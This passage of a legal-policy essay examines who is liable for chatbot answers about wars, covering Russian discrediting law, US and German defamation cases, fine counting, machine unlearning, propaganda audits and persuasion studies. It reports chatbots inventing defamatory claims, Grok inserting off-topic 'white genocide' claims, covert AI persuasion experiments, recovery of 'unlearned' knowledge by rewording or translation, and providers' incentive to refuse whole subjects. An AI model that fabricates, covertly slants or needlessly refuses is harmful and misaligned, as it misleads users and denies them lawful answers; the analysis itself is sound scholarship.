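Grok's public replies make the distinction harder to draw. A user who asks it about Bucha under a Russian official's post can make a forbidden statement appear in public without writing it. In the Campact case the order was against xAI, not the user who had asked, which seems right for an open question whose answer the user did not know. An order against the company would be less convincing if the user had supplied the claim and told the chatbot to repeat it. The user would then effectively be the author, and the company would have provided only the means of publishing the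 claim.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Knowledge is the hardest element to apply to a chatbot, because nobody at the company has read a false answer when it first appears. A court could look for knowledge in the model, in individual employees, or in the company as a whole.

Starbuck's lawyers relied on what Google's chatbot said about itself. When he asked, it replied that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams, again ruling on what was possible before anyone had gathered evidence, refused to dismiss the possibility that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. The reply is very weak proof, because a model generates text about its own design in the same way that it generates a false criminal record. Even if a model's training included the correct information about an event, that would not make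 its engineers guilty of knowing falsehood, because Article 207.3 requires that the person on trial knew the information was false.

In American law, a public figure who sues an organisation for defamation must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with "actual malice", which means that they knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Attributing malice to the company in general is not enough.

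In the Walters case, the court found no such knowledge. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, but nobody could have known that it would invent this one for Riehl. Walters also argued that it was negligent to release such a program at all. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. This part of the ruling is persuasive, because a company can know that its system will make some false statements about wars next year without knowing what any of them will be.

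The rest of the case was weak. Riehl established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was invented, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman concludes that a case this weak offers only limited lessons.

Starbuck says he notified Google repeatedly. He complained on X in December 2023, and a Google employee wrote to him, but two months later she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned. The complaint alleges that his lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. It then lists 22 false statements between 14 August and 17 October. The claim about the Capitol attack appears on four days.

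Adams held that these allegations were enough for the case to continue, because the letters might have identified the same statements and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing. She also would not rule out that the legal department was among those responsible, since creating and managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". None of this is proved yet, and the contents of the letters are still not before the court. But the ruling offers a workable way to decide when a provider knows about a chatbot's answer. The provider may not know when the chatbot first gives the answer, but may well know if the chatbot keeps repeating it after someone has complained.

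This answer works better for Starbuck than it would for a war. He knows whether he has a criminal conviction, and Google does not contend that the accusations are true. If Russia's Defence Ministry told a provider that a chatbot's answer about Bucha was false, the provider would learn only that the ministry denied it. To know that the answer was false, the provider would need evidence, and in that example the evidence supports the answer. Treating the ministry's complaint as proof that the provider knew the answer was false would repeat the inference that Russian courts drew against Orlovsky. The Russian draft of March 2026 would have avoided this difficulty, because under its "should have known" clause the mere possibility of an unlawful result was enough.

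### Is the answer speech at all?

Some American lawyers have raised a more basic doubt. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. He had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a television character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers its chatbots' output.

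On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway replied that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that early stage of the case, according to Legal Newsline. She also found that the company could rely on its users' own right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Headlines announcing that chatbots have no free-speech rights left out this second finding. The European Convention on Human Rights likewise protects the freedom to receive information, so a provider or user in Europe could object to a ban on certain answers without claiming that the model has rights.

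Conway's question may never get a final answer in this case, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and that this could defeat most claims for damages.

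To punish a chatbot's answer about a war as "false information", a government has to treat the answer as a statement that people can understand and believe. It would then have difficulty arguing that the same answer is too mechanical to count as speech.

The main rulings so far decided different things, and several are provisional:

| Case | Fault | Whose statement | Speech | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
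| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice | Court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher | Applied the constitutional rule for public figures | Judgment for OpenAI |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida, May 2025 | Not decided; most claims went ahead | Not decided | Judge not prepared to call the output speech at that stage; users have a right to receive it | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |
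| Campact against xAI, Hamburg, September 2025 | Not discussed | xAI adopted it on its public account | Treated as a factual claim that readers would believe | Interim order |
| Publisher against Google, Munich, May 2026 | Not needed for an order to stop | Google's own | Weighed reputation against free expression | Interim injunction; Google said it would appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026 | Knowledge possible after complaints; not proved | Google did not dispute, for this motion, that output can be defamatory | Applied the constitutional rule for public figures | Case continues towards evidence |

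Other disputes have produced less law. Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, attributes 24.7 million dollars of losses in a single year to Google's false statements, but in January 2026 a federal judge decided only that Google had asked too late to move the case out of the state courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). All of these cases were about harm to a person or an organisation, and none involved a state trying to protect its army's reputation.

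### What the provider does decide

Yandex is more than a bystander to what Alice says about Bucha, because people at the company decide how Alice will treat the subject even though nobody there approves each answer. When Alexander Kraynov said that avoiding an answer was the best the company could do, he was describing an editorial policy. A newspaper editor who orders the staff never to call the invasion a war is also deciding the content of articles that nobody has written yet.

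Providers make such decisions at every stage where they can intervene, from selecting the training text to setting up filters. They can also write a policy on how the model should handle disputed events and train it to follow that policy. Someone decided to build the filter that Samokhodskyi recorded acting on Alice's answer about Bucha, and chose what it should catch.

If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to say that Ukraine had staged the massacre, it would be hard to call the answer an accident of probability, because the people who gave the instruction would have chosen the claim and could know it was false. They would also be responsible for far more copies of it than most editors would be. If a law against knowingly spreading falsehoods about a war were applied honestly, this would be the clearest example of the offence, though it is also the one Russia's authorities are least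 likely to prosecute.

Providers can also correct a recurring answer once they hear about it. Sber changed GigaChat's recommendations within a day of The Bell's report. Google told the Munich court that its disputed overview no longer appeared because machine learning had revised the text. The judges noted that Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages but had not done so even after the publisher complained. When the publisher's lawyers first emailed Google, it replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then used its online form, and three weeks after their first letter Google asked for more information.

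These facts justify holding a provider responsible for the answers it designed and for those it left in place after receiving good evidence that they were false, but they do not justify treating every answer as deliberate. An engineer who tells a model to rely on news agencies has not chosen the errors those agencies make. The decisions are also spread across the people who write the policy, rate the examples and set the filter, and perhaps none of them ever sees the false answer. A civil claim against the company therefore fits better than a prosecution under Article 207.3, which requires one individual who both spread the statement and knew it was false.

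If courts treat a written policy as proof of intent, companies will have a reason to write less down. The public would then find it even harder to learn how a chatbot treats a war.

### Publisher, host or manufacturer?

Lawyers usually try to fit a new service into a category they already know. A publisher is liable for what it prints. A host, such as YouTube, stores what other people post and usually becomes liable only after someone reports the material. A manufacturer is liable for defects in its products, and in many countries this is true even if it was not careless.

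A chatbot provider resembles a publisher in that its own system generates the words, they appear under its brand, and it can influence them in advance. The Georgia court measured OpenAI against "a reasonable publisher", and the Munich judges reached a similar result without using the label. The comparison fails on review, because a newspaper prints a limited number of articles and can have a lawyer read the risky ones, while a chatbot answers each question as it arrives. If the law required a human to approve every answer, the service could not exist in its present form. A provider that faced a publisher's full liability would therefore probably refuse to discuss whole subjects.

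Like a host such as YouTube, a chatbot provider cannot read everything in advance and depends on complaints. Germany's highest civil court has ruled that a search engine need act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, partly because it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) refused to extend this rule to Google's AI Overviews because no outside author wrote the disputed text and Google could check it against its sources without contacting anyone. For the same reason, the court denied Google the protection that European Union law gives to hosts. In American law, Section 230 gives comparable protection for material that others provide. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 does not cover text that an AI generates.

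The comparison with a host also fails for removal. Unlike a YouTube video, a false answer has no address, so "removing" it means making similar answers less likely in future, and nobody can confirm that with one click. Even the Munich ruling leaves room for one part of the comparison. The judges thought a provider's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but they did not decide the point because the publisher had complained. It would be a sensible rule, since a complaint is often the first chance anyone has to learn what the chatbot said.

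A chatbot's provider can be compared to a manufacturer, since it tests its product before release, measures how often it fails, and issues new versions. Like a carmaker, it knows that some units will fail but not which ones. Conway accepted the comparison in part. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order. A missing age check could be such a defect, but a sentence about who killed civilians in Bucha is an expression, so on her distinction product law would not cover it.

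Manufacturers can also reduce their liability by warning customers, but courts disagree about how far a warning protects a chatbot's maker. In Georgia, OpenAI's repeated notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes and Riehl's own experience of its errors counted in the company's favour. Goldman points out that if such notices are always sufficient, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed. The Munich judges gave less weight to the argument that users know they must check. They wrote that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that a summary everybody had to verify would lose much of its usefulness. Differences between the two products may partly explain the disagreement. Riehl was an experienced user who had seen the warnings, whereas someone searching for a shop may read two lines and leave.

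The manufacturer comparison is useful for errors that a tester can measure, such as how often a chatbot invents casualty figures. China's assessment already works somewhat like product testing, with a permitted share of unacceptable answers. But whether an answer about a war is defective depends on who sets the standard, whereas engineers can agree that a brake has failed whatever they think of the government.

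## What would the Russian penalties do if they were applied to a language model?

Suppose a Russian court resolves these doubts against the provider and holds it liable for its chatbot's answers. The provider runs the hypothetical national service from the filter example, which receives 1,000,000 questions about the war each day. Despite its filter, the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day that blame Russian troops for a massacre the Defence Ministry denies. The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation.

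### What counts as one violation?

If each answer is a violation, 1,000 answers a day would bring fines of at least 300 million roubles a day, since the minimum company fine under Article 20.3.3 is 300,000 roubles. The total would pass Google's largest takedown fine, 21 billion roubles, in about ten weeks. If the violation is making the model available, the company would owe one fine of 300,000 to 500,000 roubles, however many people received the answers. A court could also count each failure to act on an official demand as a violation, as Article 13.41 does for platforms.

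| What the court counts | Fine for the company | After one day | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | At least 300,000 roubles | 300 million | 109.5 billion |
| Each failure to act on a demand | 800,000 to 4 million roubles, then 5% to 20% of revenue | Nothing until a deadline passes | Depends on the number of demands |
| The model's availability | 300,000 to 500,000 roubles | 300,000 to 500,000 | The same, unless officials detect it again |

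Russian administrative law normally imposes a separate penalty for each offence. Since April 2022, however, officials who find several identical offences during one inspection must punish them as one, as *The Relationship Between the Concepts of Ongoing and Repeated Administrative Offenses* (Biktuganov, 2026) explains. A provider could therefore argue for a single fine if a regulator inspected its records and found 1,000 forbidden answers, but it could owe 1,000 fines if police collected the same answers from 1,000 separate complaints. A police search of social media is probably not an inspection in this sense.

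The Constitutional Court applied this exception in April 2024 to companies that had broken currency rules by paying non-resident employees in cash. The tax service had fined them separately for each payment. The Court required one decision for all the violations found in one inspection, but the total stays the same where the law sets the fine in proportion to the money involved, according to the law firm Infralex's *Review of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 14-P* (2024). Combining violations therefore lowers a company's total fine only if the law sets a fixed sum, as Article 20.3.3 does. A parliament that wanted the larger penalty could set the fine as an amount per answer.

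Courts have counted offences inconsistently in discrediting cases. The Volgograd resident with 22 leaflets received 22 fines. But a St Petersburg court imposed a single fine of 30,000 roubles on Dmitry Kuzmin, a 19-year-old activist, for four posts over seventeen months, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *19-year-old anti-war activist fined for 'discrediting' Russian army* (2023). Ivan Kotkov, a member of the Yabloko party, paid 30,000 roubles for an anti-war sticker on his car, and a court then fined him the same amount for posting a photograph of the car (Yabloko, 2022).

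Courts also seem to have fined very few organisations for discrediting. For *Loyalty Under Duress*, the Regional Center for Human Rights (2026), a Ukrainian group, studied 1,529 rulings against individuals in occupied Crimea and came across only four cases against officials or organisations.

If each forbidden answer counted as a separate offence, officials could choose the size of the fine by repeating a question. If a question produced the forbidden answer 5% of the time, an officer who asked it 1,000 times would get about 50 such answers, worth 15 million roubles in fines, even if nobody outside the police had read one. The repeated claim is also a more natural legal unit than the single answer, because a public statement needs at least two recipients.

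The fine would also stop working as a warning before a criminal charge. A person fined for a post can avoid prosecution by keeping quiet for a year. Russia cannot prosecute a company, but a court could fine one of its managers under Article 20.3.3. If the court treated later answers as the manager's own acts, the next forbidden answer after that penalty took effect would be a crime under Article 280.3. At 1,000 such answers a day, that would take about a minute and a half. The manager could prevent it only by shutting down the service or blocking the whole subject in advance.

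### Is an old model "still accessible"?

Under the continuing-violation doctrine, the author of an old post keeps committing the offence until the post comes down. If the provider finished training its model in January, using news reports about the massacre, and parliament banned the claim in March, the provider would still be using the same parameters every day after the ban.

But the parameters are numbers, and nobody can read a sentence about the massacre in them, so in March the provider has nothing to take down. Elena Selkova's banned logo, by contrast, was visible on her page the whole time. A historian who could describe the massacre if asked has not thereby published a description of it.

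The best argument for applying the continuing-offence doctrine is that the provider knows from its own tests roughly how often the answer will appear. At a thousand times a day, it appears steadily enough that a court could treat the failure to fix the model as the offence. However, Russia's Supreme Court defines a continuing offence as a prolonged, uninterrupted failure to perform a legal duty, or to perform it properly. Article 20.3.3 contains no duty to fix a model, so a court would have to invent one before it could find the provider in continuous breach.

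A stream of answers looks more like a series of identical acts than a continuing offence. Russian lawyers discuss a separate category for such a series, but the administrative code does not contain it. Biktuganov cites an earlier study which concluded that courts must therefore either treat the series as a continuing offence or punish each act separately. In 2023 the Supreme Court treated illegal logging as a continuing offence, although it noted that the conduct had features of a series. Depending on which approach a court took, the provider would face either one fine or 1,000 a day.

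Treating each answer as a new act would at least avoid most of the European Court's objection to punishing old posts. An answer generated in April is new even if training ended in January, and the provider has had time to change the model's instructions and filter. Continual checking is also less of a burden for a company that already tests its commercial service.

How offences are counted also determines when the limitation period begins. For discrediting, that period is 90 days, according to *Loyalty Under Duress*. If each answer is an offence, the period begins when the chatbot gives the answer. The provider's liability would level off at 90,000 answers, or 27 billion roubles at the minimum fine, because the time limit on older answers would expire as new ones appeared. If the offence is the model's continued availability, the period begins only when officials discover it.

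A limitation period gives little protection under this doctrine. Crimean courts punished some people for posts from 2013 and 2014, and in most such cases did not explain why they considered the offence to be continuing. Of the 1,233 rulings the courts published, 687 gave neither the date of the offence nor the date of its discovery. A provider that received such a ruling might not know which version of its model had produced the illegal output.

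Paying the fine would not end a continuing offence either. Biktuganov thinks it is justified to treat a later detection, after a penalty, as a new offence covering the time since the previous detection. If officials fined the provider the minimum once a month, it would pay 3.6 million roubles a year, but if each answer counted as a separate offence, the fines would reach that sum in seventeen minutes.

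### What a saved chat changes

Many chatbots save a user's past conversations. A saved answer is a fixed text with a date, so it can be "still accessible" in the ordinary sense. If the chatbot gave the answer before the ban and the user can still open it, the transcript is like an old social media post except in its audience.

Even on a severe reading of the law, liability depends partly on the audience. According to Pepeliaev Group, Alexander Khinshtein, the head of the Duma's information committee, said after the Selkova ruling that liability for old material extended to closed accounts and to chats with more than two participants. A private conversation with a chatbot has one human participant. If the user publishes a link to it, however, Roskomnadzor can demand that the page be taken down, and the provider can remove it like any other host. Removing the page doesn't change the model,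 which may give the next user the same answer.

Saved chats would also give the state the proof it needs, because they record each answer's wording, time and recipient. A provider that faced a fine for every answer would therefore have a strong reason not to save chats. Users would then lose their chat histories, and the provider would lose the records it needs to investigate mistakes.

### Why a tendency is hard to delete

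The provider cannot delete the answer about the massacre the way YouTube deletes a video, but it can try to remove the underlying information from the model. Researchers call this "machine unlearning". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work published up to August 2026.

The strictest standard for making a model forget some of its training data is exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce slightly different models. An unlearning method is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. For the massacre, that data would have to include every report of it in every language, along with texts that mention it only in passing. A provider that missed some of them could meet the definition and still have a model that described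 the massacre.

Most practical methods adjust the finished model instead. Engineers can train it to make the unwanted text less likely, but this can damage its ability to write about anything else. They can also scramble the model's internal signals for the unwanted subject while leaving those for other subjects unchanged.

Xu and colleagues tested ReGLU, a method for removing knowledge from a language model. It lowered a model's average score on questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks to 35.1%, while the model kept at least 95% of its score on a general knowledge test. The removal was incomplete, since the questions have four possible answers and guessing would give about 25%. The experiments did not concern wars, and a massacre that thousands of news reports describe could be harder to remove than specialised laboratory knowledge.

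Knowledge that seems to have been removed from a model can also reappear when someone asks for it differently. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, tested six unlearning methods on three models. The researchers recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge by emphasising the key words in a question, without changing the model. Methods that removed more knowledge tended to ruin the model's general performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites earlier experiments that recovered information by rewording a question or translating it into another language. A Russian provider could therefore test its model thoroughly in Russian and not discover that it still gives the prohibited answer in Ukrainian.

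Some recovered answers may not show that the model retained the claim, because a model can guess a fact or infer it from related information. But a user cannot tell the difference from the answer, and Article 20.3.3 does not distinguish between the two cases.

A refusal or a filter hides the answer without removing the knowledge from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that confusing removal with suppression leads people to misjudge what unlearning methods can do for legal compliance. Suppression might be enough to comply with a ban on statements, since the state objects to what users read. If a law required deletion of the information itself, engineers could not reliably delete it or prove that they had.

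It would also conflict with any requirement to give the official account. To explain that the Defence Ministry denies killing civilians in a town, a model needs to represent the accusation. Removing every trace of the accusation would make the denial unintelligible.

Even a model altered to remove the information completely may get it back from elsewhere. Suppose a user discusses the massacre in January and the service stores a summary in its memory. In March the provider installs a new model, but the software adds the old summary to the user's next question, and the claim reappears in the answer. Search results and temporary copies of web pages can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone cannot show that the whole service has stopped using the information.

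Compliance would be even harder for a developer that publishes its model's parameters for download. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot change the copies on other people's computers. Those people can also retrain their copies, and even light retraining can often restore what the developer removed. Under the continuing-violation doctrine, the developer could remain liable for years for a violation it could not end. The European Court's objection to endless monitoring would be much stronger here than for a company running its own chatbot.

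A provider that controls its service can realistically make the answer rarer. But if every answer is a violation, a 99% cut, from 1,000 answers a day to ten, would still leave it with fines of about 1.1 billion roubles a year.

### The cheapest response under each rule

If the state fines each forbidden answer, the cheapest way for a company to stay in business is to refuse the whole subject. The stricter filter from the earlier example reduces forbidden answers from 1,000 to 200 a day and blocks 68,600 more lawful ones. It saves 240 million roubles a day in fines, or about 3,500 roubles for each additional lawful answer blocked. Refusing every question about the war saves the remaining 60 million roubles a day and blocks another 882,000 lawful answers, which is about 68 roubles each. An ordinary chatbot answer is very unlikely to earn the company that much.

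Treating the model's answers as a single continuing violation has the opposite effect. Even if officials imposed the minimum fine every month, it would cost the company a hundredth of a rouble per question, so the company would do best to pay and change nothing. It might still make the model refuse questions on the subject for fear of being blocked.

If the company can be penalized only for failing to act on a demand, it can wait for the demand and then block the claim in it. Article 13.41 gives a site's owner 24 hours, which is enough time to edit a filter but not to retrain a large model. The company would probably block the town's name, so users might also lose answers about its schools or train times. But if the demand requires that the claim never appear again, the demand only delays the daily fines until the deadline passes.

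A filter can insert a paragraph from the Defence Ministry as easily as a standard refusal. Repeating the official account also keeps customers who would leave if the chatbot refused to answer. T-invariant observes that the safest model would refuse every question and be useless. A provider that depends on Russian customers and state contracts would therefore have reason to prefer the ministry's paragraph under any of these counts. A provider with many users abroad might refuse, or give different answers in different languages.

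Leaving is the cheapest response for a foreign provider once the expected fines exceed its Russian profits. If each answer were fined separately, most companies would quickly reach that point. T-invariant reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are already unavailable from Russian internet addresses, although Russians reach them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. If a provider left, the forbidden answers would still reach Russia, but the authorities would have no local staff or bank account to threaten.

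A duty judged on the system as a whole would change these calculations, because one bad answer would no longer be enough for a penalty. Such a duty could also limit refusals, unlike the "exhaustive measures" exemption in the Russian draft of March 2026.

Xu and colleagues propose a test for unlearning that could be a model for a better duty. A system passes only if it retains little of the unwanted information, keeps its useful abilities, and changes little in unrelated behaviour. The examiner sets all three limits before the test. The following table applies a simplified version to the hypothetical service. To pass, the provider must let through at most 5% of forbidden answers and refuse at most 5% of questions that would have received a lawful answer.

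| Provider's choice | Forbidden answers let through | Lawful answers refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 5% | 3% | Pass |
| Stricter filter | 1% | 10% | Fail |
| Refuse every question about the war | 0% | 100% | Fail |
| Give the official account every time | 0% | 0% | Pass |

Under this duty the provider has no reason to install the stricter filter or refuse the subject, but it does have to measure the model's performance. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is forbidden, an examiner needs about 3,000 consecutive answers with none forbidden, and has to repeat the test when the model changes.

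A model that repeats the official account would also pass, at least if the state decides which statements are forbidden and the examiner counts only refusals as lost answers. Because the duty penalises refusal, it gives the provider a reason to prefer the ministry's version to silence. The limit on changes to unrelated behaviour would not help, because the answers about the massacre are the ones the state wants to change. A duty on the whole system can correct the incentive to refuse too much, but a provider would still gain nothing by giving a true answer that the ministry denies.

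## Could a narrower rule on what AI systems say about wars be justified?

A false answer about a war can hurt people who have no legal remedy. If a chatbot tells millions of users that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, it wrongs the survivors, but a defamation claim would probably fail because the answer names none of them. The Munich publisher could sue Google because the overview named its shop. Users also see one confidently worded answer and may never open the sources behind it, and a provider, or a government pressuring it, can slant that answer for everyone. These are good reasons for a rule if chatbots spread falsehoods about wars and people believe them.

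### How often chatbots repeat wartime falsehoods

Audits of Western chatbots have produced figures from 5% to about 70%, mainly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, whose paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?* appeared in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in October 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, but only four used its pages to support a falsehood.

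Earlier in 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that models absorb them. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of this. When chatbots cited Pravda, it was almost always in response to narrow questions that matched its stories and that reputable media had not covered. They call such a gap in coverage a "data void", and conclude that chatbots use poor sources when they can find nothing better.

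The two explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. Someone who invents a story about an obscure village can be fairly sure that no reputable outlet has covered it, so inventing the story also creates a gap in reliable coverage. The study is good evidence that flooding the web has not changed what chatbots say about well-covered events, but weaker evidence that nobody is exploiting such gaps.

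*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, based its test entirely on such gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers.

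One question was whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to a flat yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Such answers count towards the 70%, although Claude's is about as good as a reader could hope for. The share presented as true is therefore the better measure of harm.

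In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on how AI models responded to 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, as described in Nilsson-Julien (2026), *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, founded this supposed human-rights group, which the European Union (EU) and the United States have sanctioned. The claims should have been easy to reject. One was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Of the answers from five companies' models, 52% rejected or debunked the claims, 16.6% endorsed a claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions.

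OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and had been available only to developers. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw model from its consumer product. Both points are fair, and the figures may overstate what an ordinary user would have seen, but 16.6% is still a high rate for claims this lurid.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), examined 300 answers from four chatbots and found that 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The wording of the question affected the share, which was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded material for a fixed opinion. However, citing a source is not the same as endorsing it, and a good answer about Russia's position may need to cite a Russian ministry.

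None of these audits used a representative sample of users' questions. Data on web traffic suggest that few users follow the links. Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that ChatGPT sent about 88,000 visitors to the Russian state broadcaster RT over three months in which RT had more than 123 million page views. That count excludes people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking a link.

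Together, the audits show a real problem concentrated in obscure claims. The Western models do much better on famous events, and in Policy Genome's small test none of their answers supported the Kremlin's version. This weakens the case for borrowing from Russia, because prosecuting people who report on a war removes the independent coverage that would improve answers about obscure claims.

### Whether people believe the answers

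Chatbots can be very persuasive when users argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and human experts could change people's minds about British policy issues. AI moved opinion by about 14 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, while elite debaters moved it by just under 10, even after coaching.

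The researchers attributed the advantage largely to the number of claims an AI system made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. That number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with how much they thought the other side had made things up. This supports the argument that users cannot protect themselves. But the effect faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

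Chatbots have fewer chances to persuade people in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale showed a small shift. One openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

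The covert version failed mostly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of those users had seen any mention of it, and 40% never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Wars may come up even less often, since these users were less likely to bring up the war in Iran than jobs or the economy.

However, a person who asks what happened in Bucha has already raised the subject. The closest test of that situation is a smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable slant shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. People may hold firmer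 views about a war their own country is fighting than about social media, but the result suggests that a slanted answer to a question the user chose to ask can have some effect.

This evidence supports action against deliberate slanting more than against scattered errors. Random mistakes about villages and casualty figures may push readers in different directions, whereas an instruction to the model pushes them all the same way. Velez and colleagues mention an example from May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were off topic, but a slanted answer to a direct question about a war would be much harder to spot.

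### What international law allows

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the most widely accepted treaty on free expression. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1973, and it still binds Russia, which left the European human-rights system in 2022. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada's *Constitutionality of the Code of Administrative Offences of the Russian Federation*, a brief to Russia's Constitutional Court, relied on the Covenant to challenge the discrediting article. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

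Under Article 19(3), a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim, and be necessary for that aim. The listed aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. They do not include a vague wish to protect an army's good name.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply these tests. A law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. The state must identify the specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that works. The Committee adds that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army, and Article 20.3.3 comes very close to such a prohibition.

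A general ban on false statements about wars would be hard to justify under the necessity test on present evidence. A government would have to connect particular answers to particular harm, and the research so far consists of audits that did not measure what users believed and persuasion experiments on subjects other than war. The informal pressure on Yandex would fail before reaching the necessity test, because a politician's complaint on social media is not law.

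Supporters of regulation can point to Article 20(1) of the Covenant, which requires states to prohibit "propaganda for war". The UN Human Rights Committee held in its General Comment No. 11 that this duty is fully compatible with freedom of expression. But IRIS, a European legal newsletter, notes that under the later General Comment, the Article 20 prohibitions must still pass the Article 19(3) tests. The United States has entered a reservation to Article 20, so the article would be a weak basis for any rule that American providers had to follow everywhere.

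Article 20(1) is a poor fit for most false answers about a war. A chatbot that wrongly says Russia has captured Volnoye is not advocating an invasion. The UN Human Rights Committee explained that the prohibition also excludes advocacy of self-defence, and governments that start wars usually say they are defending themselves, as Russia did in 2022. Someone therefore has to decide who the aggressor is before applying the ban, and a government at war cannot credibly make that decision about itself. The Committee also said that states must themselves refrain from war propaganda. For Russia, that duty applies first to official statements justifying the invasion, which its courts use as the measure of truth.

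### What "automated" means for a chatbot

France has made a more detailed attempt to limit a ban on false claims. In December 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets a judge stop the online spread of misleading claims in the three months before a national election. It noted that the law applied only to claims spread in an "artificial or automated, massive, and intentional" way. The Council also excluded opinions, parodies and simple exaggerations, and required that both the falsehood and the risk to the vote be manifest.

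The French legislature was thinking of fake accounts and programs that repost the same message thousands of times. There, "automated" separates a manipulation campaign from an ordinary person who shares a false story. A chatbot's answers are all automated, so if the word referred to how a text is written, every answer would meet the condition. A provider could reply that the law concerns how a claim spreads, and that a chatbot doesn't spread claims by itself because each user asks for the answer. That argument is reasonable for a private chat, but weaker for Grok's replies on X or for summaries that Google shows to people who only wanted search results.

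"Massive" would not narrow the rule much either, because a popular chatbot can give the same false answer to thousands of people. The rule's scope would therefore depend almost entirely on "intentional", which would exclude Mistral's inconsistent answers about Volnoye but include a provider that told its model to deny a massacre. If a legislature copied the French wording but dropped intent, on the grounds that machines have none, the rule would cover almost any widely repeated mistake. It would be better to apply the intent requirement to the people who train and instruct the model.

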